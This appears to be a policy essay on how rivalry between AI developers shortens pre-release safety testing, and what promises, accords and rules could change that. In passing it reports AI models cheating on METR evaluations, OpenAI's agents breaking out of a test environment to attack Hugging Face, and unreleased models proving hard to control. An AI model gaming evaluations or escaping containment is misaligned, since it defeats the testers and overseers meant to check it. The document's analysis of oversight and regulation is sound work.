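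In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, also asked the industry to adopt pacing, with no visible effect on how long METR had to test its models. *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) describes that model as the company's first release since then. METR had ten business days with it, the same as with the earlier Mythos 5.1. A company can support pacing without lengthening its testing window, but the two releases were only three weeks apart.

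### Models that stay inside the company

Some employees think the strongest models shouldn't be released at all. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many staff no longer believed such models could be released safely. In internal tests, the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to control. Some people wanted to keep future frontier models for internal use, while others thought the companies should stop training new ones. Employees also feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

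An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even when this was costly, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to allow for more security.

Worried employees are more likely than contented ones to talk to a journalist, so the article can't show how common these views are. But its main claim fits the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra, and neither company denied having models that it wasn't ready to release. If the claim is right, doubts about safety now lead companies to hold back their strongest models for longer than they would if they considered only their rivals.

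That wouldn't end the race, since staff can still use an unreleased model to help build the next one. Anthropic's spokesperson said, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." A long delay before public release could therefore look like caution while the company takes most of the risk internally. In that case, the testing period before employees get access matters more, and hardly any dates for it are public.

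### Other reasons for a short window

Only the Financial Times report and the code red include direct testimony that a rival affected a developer's schedule. In the other cases, the short windows could have several causes.

OpenAI's own explanation was automation, and it has some merit. METR's finding about o3's tampering rested on 24 runs. Seventeen months later, Apollo Research ran one task 10,000 times in the three days it had with GPT-6 Astra. But automation mostly speeds up tests that already exist. The GPT-4o update passed its automated tests, while experts who talked to the model sensed a problem.

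Smaller steps between models also reduce the need for a long testing window. If a new version is only slightly better than one that testers know well, they can concentrate on what has changed. This explanation fits GPT-5.1-Codex-Max well. METR projected the trend six months ahead and concluded that OpenAI's models would probably stay below the level that worried it unless progress suddenly sped up. The explanation doesn't fit o3, which OpenAI's testers had for only days, although METR found that it was more capable than any other public model and had exceeded METR's projections. METR also considered Mythos 5.2 a substantial step beyond Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

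Developers also test earlier snapshots, so the period just before launch is only the last part of testing. METR has begun to examine whole companies as well as single models. Its second such exercise ran from August to October 2026, and its report on Anthropic drew on much more internal information than METR had received for the Mythos 5.2 evaluation. An evaluator may learn more from a few months of access like this than from ten days with each new model.

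Early testing can't replace testing the final version. The problem with GPT-4o came from combining changes that OpenAI had tested separately.

These methods haven't fully made up for the lost time, since evaluators still report that time limited their results, as METR did for o3 and the UK AI Security Institute did for GPT-6 Astra. Their reports show that useful work remained when the models came out. They don't prove that the testing windows were too short for a sensible release decision, because testers would probably like more time under any conditions.

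METR's agreement with OpenAI on GPT-5.6 Sol is a reason to take such complaints seriously. OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on confidential information, though METR says it changed no conclusions because of the review. An evaluator that needs a developer's permission and wants access to its next model has little reason to exaggerate its complaints.

### What more time would have found

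Longer testing helps most when evaluators have a suitable test but not enough time to finish it. The clearest example is the UK institute's unfinished testing of Astra as an agent. With more time, OpenAI could also have built the specially trained versions its critics wanted, and evaluators might have found abilities that were slow to emerge, as some of GPT-4's were.

More time with the final model helps much less when the tests no longer work. METR had the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol, but the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. Counting those attempts as failures gave a time horizon of about 11 hours, while counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR didn't consider either figure a reliable measurement. Another week of runs on the same tasks wouldn't have settled how to count the cheating.

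A few weeks earlier, METR (2026) had tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to put an upper limit on what the model could do. The model did too well for these tasks to set a limit, and METR would have needed harder ones, which take a long time to write.

Evaluators could write those tasks between launches, before any testing window opens, but frequent releases leave less time for this. In September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra and two cheaper models, with GPT-6.1 Astra planned for the following month. A rival can therefore weaken testing, even if testing windows stay the same length, by pushing a developer to release new models faster than evaluators can write tests for them.

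Developers sometimes know about a model's faults when they release it and have to decide what to do about them. According to Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison when it worked as an agent without the usual extra safeguards. Anthropic released it with those safeguards in place. It also set its cybersecurity misuse filters to block more than necessary until it could train them to make fewer mistakes.

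A developer can launch on time with less risk by using strict filters. The product will be worse at first, because the filters will refuse some harmless requests until they improve. Customers notice these refusals immediately, so competition will push the developer to loosen the filters soon, and testers will then need to check them again after the launch.

More testing time before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while they were being tested, so more days in the same badly sealed environment would have given them more chances to get out.

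## What promises between developers can change

Two developers that both want more time for testing could agree to wait. In Qi's example, each firm earns 0.215 if they race and 0.358 if both wait until time 2.40, so an agreement would raise their profits by two-thirds. But either could then take 70% of the market by launching just before the agreed date. Each developer can believe the other's promise only if it would notice a breach and the other would lose more than it gained by breaking the agreement.

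### When a promise is believable

Qi finds that firms ignore unbacked promises, while credible promises can move both releases to 2.40. This achieves more than 99% of the best possible social welfare in the example. If harm to outsiders counts ten times as heavily, this falls to about 87%, because firms promise to wait only as long as waiting benefits them. But Qi's proof assumes that a firm cannot launch early after making a credible promise, and preventing early launches is the difficult part.

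Firms that expect to race again can lose more than they gain by breaking a promise. Suppose Qi's two firms compete again with every new model and have promised each other to wait until 2.40 each time. A firm that launches a moment early earns 0.501 from that model instead of 0.358, a gain of 0.143. If its rival then stops trusting it and they go back to racing, it earns 0.215 from every later model, a loss of 0.143 each time. Breaking the promise therefore benefits the firm only if the current model matters more to it than all later ones together. The size of the first-mover advantage makes no difference here, because a larger advantage raises the gain from breaking the promise and the loss from later races equally. Qi, however, expects promises to be harder to keep when the advantage is large.

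Frontier developers release new models every few weeks or months, so one that breaks its promise could lose many later races. The promise fails if a developer thinks the next model will settle who leads for good. It also weakens if the rival is slow to notice a breach, since a firm that launches early three times before it is caught benefits three times before it loses anything.

Some promises need no penalty. If customers take time to settle in, as in Smirnov and Wait's rule, waiting can already be an equilibrium for two firms with equally good models, so a promise only has to convince each firm that the other will wait.

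A promise about testing time would be fairly easy to check, because launch dates are public and evaluators often publish how long they had with a model. A promise to test thoroughly would be harder to check, because a developer could keep to the agreed number of days but assign fewer people to the work. Promises about the speed of development would be harder still, because outsiders cannot see most of that work.

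### Two firms that can slow down

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (September 2026), Fudenberg and Koh study when two profit-seeking firms would slow down without a government forcing them to. Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (paused) and 1 (racing), and can change it at any time. Safety work advances at a steady speed $g$ between 0 and 1. There is no danger unless the more capable firm's AI is beyond what safety work can handle. When it is, a disaster can happen at any moment and end both firms' profits for good. The danger can grow as the AI gets further ahead of safety work.

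A firm with ability $A$, whose rival has ability $B$, earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\,bA-cB},$$

where $b$ measures how much its own progress raises its profits and $c$ how much its rival's progress lowers them. Let $h$ be the rate of disaster while the firms race. (If the rate rises with the gap, $h$ is the constant rate that would make racing equally attractive.) The outcome depends on how $h$ compares with two cutoffs:

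$$(1-g)(b-c) \quad\text{and}\quad (1-g)\,b.$$

With $b = 2$, $c = 1$ and $g = 1/2$, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1.0. The table gives one example from each of the three regions, using the discount rate of 3 from the paper's examples. Payoffs are for two firms that start level, at the limit of what safety work can handle.

| Rate of disaster while racing | Each firm's payoff if both race | If both pace | What can be an equilibrium |
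|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.435 | 0.400 | Only racing |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.400 | Racing or pacing |
| 1.5 | 0.286 | 0.400 | Only pacing |

The lower cutoff is a disaster rate of 0.5, below which both firms do better if both race than if both pace. Profits grow at a rate of 1 when both race and 0.5 when both pace, so racing adds 0.5 to growth. No agreement can hold below the cutoff, because either firm can speed up and secure at least the payoff it would get if both raced, whatever the other does.

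The upper cutoff is the level of danger above which a firm that is ahead would slow down even if its rival never did. By slowing from 1 to 0.5, the firm gives up progress that would have raised its profits at a rate of 1.0, so it slows down once the danger exceeds 1.0.

In effect, the firms compare the danger with the extra growth that racing brings. If racing would make profits grow 20 percentage points a year faster, an agreement to pace can hold only if racing carries a yearly disaster risk of roughly 20% or more. The required risk is this high because the firms count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if the firms also cared about losses to other people. Faster safety work also helps, because the firms then give up less progress by pacing. If $g$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the cutoffs fall to 0.1 and 0.2.

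### Slowing down first

Between the two cutoffs, both firms prefer pacing, but neither can bring it about alone. In one of the paper's examples, $h$ is 0.9 and one firm is slightly ahead, by 0.1 units of ability. The leader's payoff is 0.345 if it keeps racing, 0.340 if it paces while its rival catches up and then races on, and 0.370 if the rival joins in pacing after catching up.

The leader therefore risks losing 1.5% for a chance to gain 7%. On these figures, slowing down first is worthwhile if the leader thinks there is more than about a 17% chance that its rival will join in. This is true only because its lead is small. If the danger is constant and the lead is more than about 0.29, the leader does better by racing, even if it is certain the rival would join. Close rivals give up the least by agreeing to slow down together, although they also have the most reason to preempt each other.

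An agreement can also come too late. If the firms are already beyond what safety work can handle, they remain in danger until it catches up, even if they pause. With a constant danger of 0.9, two level firms will pause if safety work needs less than about 0.12 units of time to catch up, and keep racing if it needs longer.

### The threat of renewed racing

Fudenberg and Koh show that a simple threat can keep two firms to an agreement. Both firms pace as long as neither has raced, and if either races, both race forever. The threat is believable between the two cutoffs because racing is also an equilibrium there, meaning that each firm does best to race if its rival does. Above the upper cutoff, the firms don't need the threat. The arrangement is fragile, though, because a single false alarm would start a permanent race.

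The threat works only if firms notice a breach quickly. In another version of the model, a firm sees its rival's new abilities only when the rival deploys them, after a monitoring lag. A firm that secretly races during the lag builds up a lead that its rival can never recover. With the same figures as before and a constant danger, the longest lag that pacing can survive is:

| Rate of disaster while racing | Longest monitoring lag |
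|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.09 |
| 0.8 | 0.35 |
| 0.9 | 0.61 |
| 1.0 or more | Any |

For comparison, profits double every 1.4 units of time when both firms pace. The example assumes very impatient firms, so these figures illustrate the pattern rather than real deadlines. An agreement that is only slightly better than racing requires breaches to be detected almost instantly, but there is more time to notice one when the danger is greater.

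Lags could be long in practice, since OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly both have unreleased models far more powerful than anything on the market. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that an outside evaluator working in each company could shorten the lag or remove it. This could support an agreement only if the evaluator is allowed to tell the other company what it finds.

### What one lab's restraint achieves

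Gan's model of three labs puts numbers on the difference between a common rule and one company's promise. The dangerous stage that the labs have to get through runs from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses the best human scientists in every field. Going slower gives safety research more time, so in the cases compared here another month of delay lowers the total danger. A lab accepts another month only if the danger falls by enough:

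| How the labs choose their speed | Reduction in danger needed for another month | Length of the stage | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all | 0.25 points | 69 months | 6% |
| Each for itself, with no reward for arriving first | 0.75 points | 55 months | 12% |
| Each for itself, with a prize that depends on speed | 8.3 points | 18 months | 75% |

(One point is roughly a 1% chance of catastrophe when the danger is small. The chance under a common rule falls to 4% if every lab also spends a quarter of its computing power on safety instead of a twentieth.)

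Under a common rule, a month of delay costs the labs only the 0.25% by which they discount later income. A lab that decides alone counts just a third of the danger it creates, so it needs three times the reduction in danger to justify the same loss. In a race for the prize, a month's delay also lowers the lab's chance of winning, which costs it another 2.5%. The lab therefore needs a reduction of 3 × (0.25 + 2.5), or about 8.3 percentage points, to justify waiting a month.

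If only one lab slows down, most of the danger remains. All three labs start by putting half of their computing power into research that makes AI more capable:

| Research share after the cut | Rivals' response if one lab cuts alone | Chance of catastrophe, one lab alone | Chance of catastrophe, all three labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% |
| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% |

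Even a lab that almost stops achieves only about a quarter of what the same rule would achieve if every lab followed it. Gan's payoff formula also implies that the lab's own expected payoff falls by about a fifth, while each rival's more than doubles because the rivals face less danger and have one fewer competitor.

These are results for a scenario, not forecasts. The AI Futures Project, which publishes scenarios of AI development, supplied the 18 months, the 75%, the three companies and the estimate of how much safety measures help. Gan assumed that racing labs put half of their computing power into research and that the prize makes up half of the industry's value, then chose the strength of the contest to fit those assumptions. If the stage lasts less than about 13 months at full speed, no strength of contest produces the assumed behavior.

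A 69-month stage also requires a near halt to research, cutting its share of computing power from 50% to 0.06%. If a common rule could delay the end of the stage by no more than a year, the stage would last 30 months and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47%. Neither figure reflects what customers lose by waiting or what foreign competitors do in the meantime.

Gan concludes that a voluntary promise to adopt the common speed would not hold, because each lab would gain by speeding up again. But the labs in this model choose their speed once and can't respond to each other, so no threat can hold them to a promise. The same payoff formula suggests that the threat of renewed racing could be a strong deterrent if they could respond. A lab that secretly returned to full speed while the others kept their word would gain about 40%. If the others noticed at once and resumed racing too, each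 lab would get only about 30% of what the agreement offered. Whether a promise can hold therefore depends largely on how quickly the labs would detect a breach, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made such a promise on its own. According to Qi, the company's rules for handling severe risks, called the Responsible Scaling Policy, committed it to stop scaling up its models, or to hold back new ones, whenever its safety work fell behind their abilities. Anthropic dropped that commitment in February 2026. Its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, said that holding back alone "wouldn't actually help anyone" while other developers continued.

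That claim is too strong in Gan's model, where one lab's near halt lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57%, but helps the lab's own shareholders least. Delaying a faulty model also prevents the harm that model would have done, although criminals may be able to use a rival's instead. Kaplan's explanation does fit the commercial side of the result, since the lab that holds back bears the cost while others get most of the benefit.

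Anthropic's promise was public, so others could see the company withdraw it. But Anthropic had written the policy itself and could rewrite it if it accepted some criticism. Qi treats the change as direct confirmation that competition makes unilateral restraint untenable. One case can't confirm that, and developers sometimes hold models back without any agreement, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra.

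### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can instead promise to be careful only as long as its rivals are. This is easier to believe than an unconditional promise, because the company doesn't have to keep it while a careless rival takes its customers. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has a clause of this kind, about rivals that release high-risk systems without comparable safeguards. Critics saw the clause as an excuse to lower standards.

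Such a clause resembles Fudenberg and Koh's threat, and it could deter a rival that would rather both companies be careful than neither. It has little effect on a rival that expects to profit before anyone responds. OpenAI also judges for itself whether another company's safeguards are comparable, so a misjudgment could lower standards even if no company had broken a promise.

A clause that lets a company relax its safeguards in response to a rival could lower standards step by step, as each company cites the other. OpenAI's April 2025 version limits this by requiring the company to announce any adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Two companies that both followed such a rule could not keep undercutting each other. But a company without one could still lower its standards, and the others would then lower theirs most of the way to its level.

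The clause covers safeguards but not launch dates, so a developer can keep every safeguard its policy requires and still cut two weeks from testing because a rival is about to launch.

### The call for pacing

Seven months after Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, its chief executive proposed that the whole industry slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons: AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors, and OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei argues that a more capable group of agents that was no better aligned could have done catastrophic damage. Under his definition of pacing, companies could keep training models but would take adequate time to align and safeguard them, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had done so.

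His plan has three steps:

- Each company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of employees, so that they can check whether it keeps its safety commitments and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others. This step doesn't slow anyone down, but it could shorten the monitoring lag, as an agreement on speed would require. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. But bank supervisors answer to a government that can punish the bank, while an evaluator invited by the company can mainly report what it finds.

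Fudenberg and Koh mention that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk soon supported the idea. More than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies have also signed a statement asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools for pacing. This support matters because, between the two cutoffs, each firm's decision depends on whether it expects the other to slow down, and public statements can change that expectation. But a leader who intends to keep racing would also like rivals to slow down, so public support is weak evidence that a leader will do so.

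Amodei reports in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators. He also outlines a law that would include speed limits, which suggests that he doesn't expect promises alone to be enough. Mowshowitz notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that OpenAI also wants to pace the frontier.

Amodei's second essay describes another way for a promise to spread, which he calls a "race to the top". When recruits choose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. If so, keeping a promise has benefits as well as disadvantages. He offers no measurements, however, and his company benefits from the story. Recruits also can't respond to practices they can't see from outside, so this process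 is more likely to spread the use of outside evaluators than an extra week of careful work.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Gan, who quotes its text, lists four layers:

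- internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned
- an internal team that makes sure the controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that oversees the results

The companies will also meet regularly to set safety standards. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the White House is considering whether to make the framework binding. That would add consequences for breaking it, but the companies still wouldn't have promised to slow down.

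Audits could still make each model safer. In a model of the race, Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%. The labs respond by raising research's share from 50% to 75%, using computing power that had served customers, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 54%. If audits instead made safety research more productive, the labs would race faster, which would cancel between a quarter and a third of the benefit. The simulated labs place no value on serving customers during the race, so they probably speed up more readily than real companies would.

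The Accord could also help with a later promise about speed or testing time, because outside auditors would already be in place to check it. But it doesn't require companies to publish audit results, so a rival might not be able to tell whether a company has kept its promise.

### Promises that shrink the prize

Developers could also make promises that reduce the value of winning. Under a windfall clause, a company commits to donate a large share of any extremely large profits from AI. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* adds such a promise to Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model, in which the leading team chooses only as much safety as its lead allows.

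Suppose the leader is ahead by 0.1 and each firm minds losing half as much as it minds a disaster. Without a clause, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2, which means an 80% chance of disaster. Now suppose both firms have signed a clause that makes the winner give away 87% of its profits, and each values a donated dollar at 60 cents. The loser still gets some satisfaction from the winner's donations, so it matters less who wins. The leader then chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.20 to 0.65, even though it would give away most of its profits if it won, because a disaster no longer threatens the prize.

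In this example, the leader gains from the right clause as long as it values a donated dollar at 17 cents or more. If the firms place no value on the donations, the clause has no effect on safety. A leader far enough ahead to be fully safe anyway gains nothing by joining.

The report finds that firms have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that learning who is ahead rarely makes them want to leave. It proposes that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so that no firm gives up profits alone. Enforcement is the weak point, since a company with an enormous windfall might be powerful enough to obstruct the courts.

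Gan's model also suggests that cutting the prize from half of the industry's value to a quarter would lower the share of computing power spent on research from 50% to about 8%, and the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 49%. This would reduce the chance of catastrophe more than one lab could by almost stopping its research.

A windfall clause would have little effect on ordinary launches, however, because nobody earns a windfall by releasing a model two weeks early. A promise to donate a fixed share of all profits wouldn't help in Qi's example either, because it would reduce the leader's and the follower's profits in the same proportion and leave the release date unchanged.

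Publishing research would also shrink the prize. If every lab published its findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the speed set by the common rule. Gan calls this an ideal case. In practice, labs publish late and keep some work private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

### Competition law

Competition law generally forbids agreements between rivals that raise their profits at customers' expense, and an agreement to launch later can look like one. Waiting together would also make the products better and safer, but the developers would have to convince a court that this was their purpose and that customers gained more than they lost.

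There is good reason to be suspicious of promises between developers, because companies that can agree to delay a dangerous product could use the same kind of agreement to delay a costly improvement. In 1969 the US government accused the country's car makers of agreeing to hold back equipment that reduced pollution, and they settled the case that year.

Gan points to US Justice Department guidance that applies a "rule of reason" to certain joint ventures and to work on common standards, which means the authorities weigh the harm to competition against the benefits. Gan argues for treating safety standards and limits on research speed separately from agreements on prices or output, though the model can't show that an exemption would be harmless. An agreement not to release a model until it passes certain tests is probably easier to defend than an agreement not to launch before October. An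 analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, which Gan cites, says that even the Accord's regular meetings may raise concerns.

The law also makes promises harder to check. Developers would need to know each other's progress and release plans, but competitors who exchange such information risk legal trouble. An independent evaluator could receive it from each company and report only whether that company had kept its promise. Amodei acknowledges that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and would need government support.

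### Who gains from a joint delay

Critics suspect that the leading companies want to slow the race because they are winning it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, but objects to letting the industry police itself, noting that Anthropic is ahead and preparing to go public. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, is harsher, writing that the word "frontier" in Amodei's proposal "functions like a moat".

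Whether joint restraint protects the leader depends on what the companies limit. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader waits while the company behind races to catch up, so the leader loses its advantage. If every company slows down by the same proportion, the leader keeps its lead. A limit on model capability that rises as safety work advances is therefore harder to dismiss as self-serving than a proportional slowdown.

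The same choice affects whether an agreement can last. A company that is behind has little reason to sign a promise that keeps it behind, and if it refuses, the others have a reason to keep racing. Letting it catch up makes signing more attractive, but the leaders then have to accept more rivals at the frontier. Minimum testing times are easier to apply fairly, since a four-week wait doesn't stop a smaller company from training a better model. The wait may still be harder on a new company, because an established developer can sell its older models in the meantime.

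## What public rules can change

A government can bind companies that would never sign an agreement, and it can punish those that break the rules. A rule's effect on testing time depends on how it changes the two causes of early release, which are the larger market share that goes to the first firm and the harm that falls on outsiders. Some rules change neither cause, so they don't lengthen testing.

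Qi compares four policies in the two-firm release example. A minimum standard, which lets a company release a model only once it meets a set level of safety, comes out best. A mandatory waiting period, meaning a fixed time between declaring a model finished and releasing it, comes out worst, below having no rule at all. But the result for waiting periods rests on a mistake, and Qi also has both firms releasing early when only one would. The table corrects both errors and adds a rule that shrinks the first mover's market share:

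| Rule | First release | Second release | Quality of the first | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 2.40 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Waiting period of 0.19 | 0.57 | 2.59 | 0.32 | 0.06 |
| Tax on expected harm | 0.78 | 2.54 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| First mover's share cut from 70% to 55% | 1.05 | 2.40 | 0.65 | 0.53 |
| Minimum standard at the socially best level | 2.64 | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.71 |

### A minimum standard

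The socially best release date in the example is 2.64, when quality reaches 0.93. If the law requires that quality, neither firm can release before 2.64, so neither can win the larger share by releasing slightly before the other. Neither firm wants to wait longer, because by then a firm with no rival would lose profit by delaying. Both release at 2.64 and split the market.

Each firm then earns 0.357, about as much as if both had agreed to wait, but neither has to trust the other. Companies that complain about rivalry should therefore welcome such a rule if it binds all their competitors.

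The level matters a great deal:

| Required quality | Release dates | Firms' profits | Social welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 and 2.40 | 0.215 each | 0.06 |
| 0.40 | 0.51 and 2.40 | 0.266 and 0.215 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | Both at 0.69 | 0.233 each | 0.00 |
| 0.70 | Both at 1.20 | 0.310 each | 0.46 |
| 0.93 | Both at 2.64 | 0.357 each | 0.71 |
| 0.99 | Both at 4.61 | 0.312 each | 0.62 |

Qi concludes that any standard between the race's quality and the best level improves welfare. The third row, where the law requires a quality of 0.50, is an exception. The first product is then good enough that the second firm would rather share the market immediately than wait until 2.40, so society gets two half-finished products instead of one poor one and one good one. This happens only for standards between about 0.46 and 0.52, but it shows how a weak standard can become the level at which everyone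 releases.

In this example, setting the standard too high loses much less welfare than setting it too low. A requirement of 0.99 nearly doubles the wait but still achieves 89% of the best possible welfare. The loss would be larger if foreign rivals could use the delay to take over the market, or if the delayed model would have prevented harm, for instance by finding security flaws.

### When safety is hard to measure

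Qi assumes that a regulator can measure a model's quality exactly. Real tests make errors, and some kinds of error do more damage than others.

Suppose a test rates every model 0.10 too high. Models then pass at a true quality of 0.83, both firms release at 1.77, and welfare is 0.65 instead of 0.71. The firms still can't undercut each other, so most of the benefit remains. Random errors are worse if developers can retake the test. A model with a 10% chance of passing on each attempt has a 65% chance of passing at least once in ten. Developers would then compete by submitting models earlier and more often. A regulator could limit the number of attempts or use new tests each time, but good tests take a long time to write.

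Some dangers may have no measure reliable enough to base a legal limit on. METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended so heavily on how METR counted the model's cheating that whether the model exceeded a legal limit might have depended mostly on the counting method.

Developers would also concentrate on whatever the standard measures, as English hospitals did with waiting times in the 1990s. Qi notes that the European bodies writing technical standards for AI have repeatedly missed their deadlines. If nobody can say precisely what a model has to achieve, requiring it to meet a standard in effect delays its release for an unknown length of time.

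### Liability and safety taxes

A government can make developers pay for harm instead of setting a level of safety. A safety tax charges a firm at release for the harm its model is likely to do, and liability makes the firm pay afterwards if the harm occurs.

In Qi's example, a tax equal to the expected harm moves the first release from 0.38 to 0.78. A firm with the whole market would lose money by releasing at 0.38, because it would owe 0.46 in tax on a product worth 0.32. The tax closes 54% of the gap between welfare without a rule and the best possible welfare, and this figure happens to be the same with one early release or two.

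The tax can't close the rest of the gap because it depends on a model's quality and not on the order of release. The first firm to release still gets 70% of the market, so once a product is worth more than its tax, the firms go back to trying to release before each other. Qi also charges each firm in proportion to its market share. Charging each firm for all the harm its product does would delay the first release only slightly more, to 0.87. A tax delays release more when the potential harm, and the tax with it, is larger. If both were ten times as large, the first release would come at 1.56 under Qi's method of charging, though the best date would then be 3.29.

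How much of the harm should a developer pay for? The obvious answer is all of it, but Choi and colleagues find that this is wrong for a firm that doesn't also collect all of the benefit. Let $\lambda$ be the chance that a technology is unsafe, $P$ the firm's profit from a safe one, $C$ the benefit to its customers beyond what they pay, $L$ the firm's liability for an accident and $H$ the harm that others bear. Leaving aside what anyone learns from a launch, a lone firm gains by launching if

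$$(1-\lambda)P > \lambda L,$$

and society gains if

$$(1-\lambda)(P+C) > \lambda(L+H).$$

The two conditions agree at every level of risk if, and only if,

$$\frac{H}{L} = \frac{C}{P}.$$

If customers gain $3 for every $1 of profit, the firm should pay for a quarter of the harm. A firm that paid for all of it would still collect only a quarter of the benefit, so it would keep some worthwhile products off the market.

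That is enough for a firm without rivals. With two firms, the first-mover advantage can still cause a rush, but more liability can offset it. In the earlier example with identical risks, perfect tests and a 55% chance that a technology is unsafe, once an accident costs more than about 1.31 periods' profit, testing is the better choice whatever the rival does. But a penalty high enough to restrain two rivals may be too high for a firm with none, and a court can't easily adjust damages to how close the competition was.

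Liability can also restore the deterrent missing from Tan's model of a shared disaster, because a fine that only the responsible firm pays makes leading more expensive than following. It can't do this for the very worst disasters, because a company can't pay more than it owns and no court would be left to collect after human extinction. It also doesn't work for harms that are hard to trace to a particular model.

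### What a regulator cannot see

Developers and regulators may disagree about how dangerous a model is. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles found in a 2026 paper, summarized by Choi and colleagues, that an ordinary tax on harm doesn't produce the best outcome in that case, because the regulator can't observe what the developer believes.

Making developers pay for accidents doesn't ensure enough testing if they underestimate the risk. Suppose an accident would cost society $10 billion and the law makes the developer pay all of it. A developer that puts the chance of an accident at 1 in 10,000 expects a cost of $1 million, while one that puts it at 1 in 100 expects a cost of $100 million. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the first developer tests far too little. Raising the penalty a hundredfold would correct this but would also stop the second developer from releasing almost anything. The regulator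 can't adjust the penalty to each developer's confidence, because an overconfident developer and one with a truly safe model both say the risk is low.

A charge set in advance from the regulator's own estimate of the risk would not reflect what the developer had learned by building the model. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles propose a two-stage policy, with one set of rules for experimenting with a model and another for releasing it to the public. Testing comes between the two stages, so the decision to release can depend on results that both the regulator and the developer have seen.

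The analysis covers only one developer. Overconfidence is probably a bigger problem when there are several, because the one that most underestimates the danger is likely to launch first.

### A mandatory waiting period

Qi's most surprising claim is that a waiting period always makes released models worse. Under the rule, a developer declares its model finished, stops working on it, and releases it after a wait of $\Delta$. According to Qi, firms respond by declaring exactly $\Delta$ earlier, so they still release at time 0.38, but with models they stopped working on sooner. With a wait of 0.19, quality would fall from 0.32 to 0.17.

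The payoffs in the paper don't support this. A firm that declares its model finished at time $a$ earns nothing until $a + \Delta$, so its profit is smaller by the factor $e^{-0.1\Delta}$. The same is true of a firm that follows:

$$\text{leader} = e^{-0.1\Delta} \times 0.7\,V(a),$$

$$\text{follower} = e^{-0.1\Delta} \times 0.3\,V(2.40).$$

The factor cancels when a firm compares leading with following, so the two are equally good at $a = 0.38$, as they are without the rule. Qi's appendix includes this division but still gives the earlier date. The firms finish their models when they would have without the rule, and at the same quality. A wait of 0.19 only delays the releases and lowers every firm's profits by 2%.

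A wait like that is nearly useless, but it doesn't make things worse. It can help only if someone uses the time to fix the model. When SecureBio found that a variant of GPT-6.2 Astra rarely refused requests about evading DNA screening, OpenAI supplied a corrected variant within days. If the law had barred changes to the model after submission, the finding could have led only to rejection or to a new submission and another full wait.

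Allowing repairs during the waiting period creates a different problem, because firms can declare their models finished sooner and count on improving them later. Suppose that repairs remove a fifth of a model's remaining shortfall in quality. In Qi's example, firms would then declare their models finished at a quality of 0.16 instead of 0.38, and the first model would still have a quality of 0.32 at release. If repairs help the leader and the follower alike, the final quality at which leading and following are equally good stays the same. Qi expects a waiting period to improve quality if further work is allowed, but this leaves out the firms' freedom to start the period sooner.

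The rule therefore has to define what counts as a finished model. Otherwise, a developer might submit an early snapshot, keep training during the waiting period, and release a model very different from the one reviewed. One solution is to start the waiting period only when the model has passed a set of basic tests, and to restart it after any change larger than a repair. This combines a waiting period with a minimum standard, and much of the rule's effect comes from the standard.

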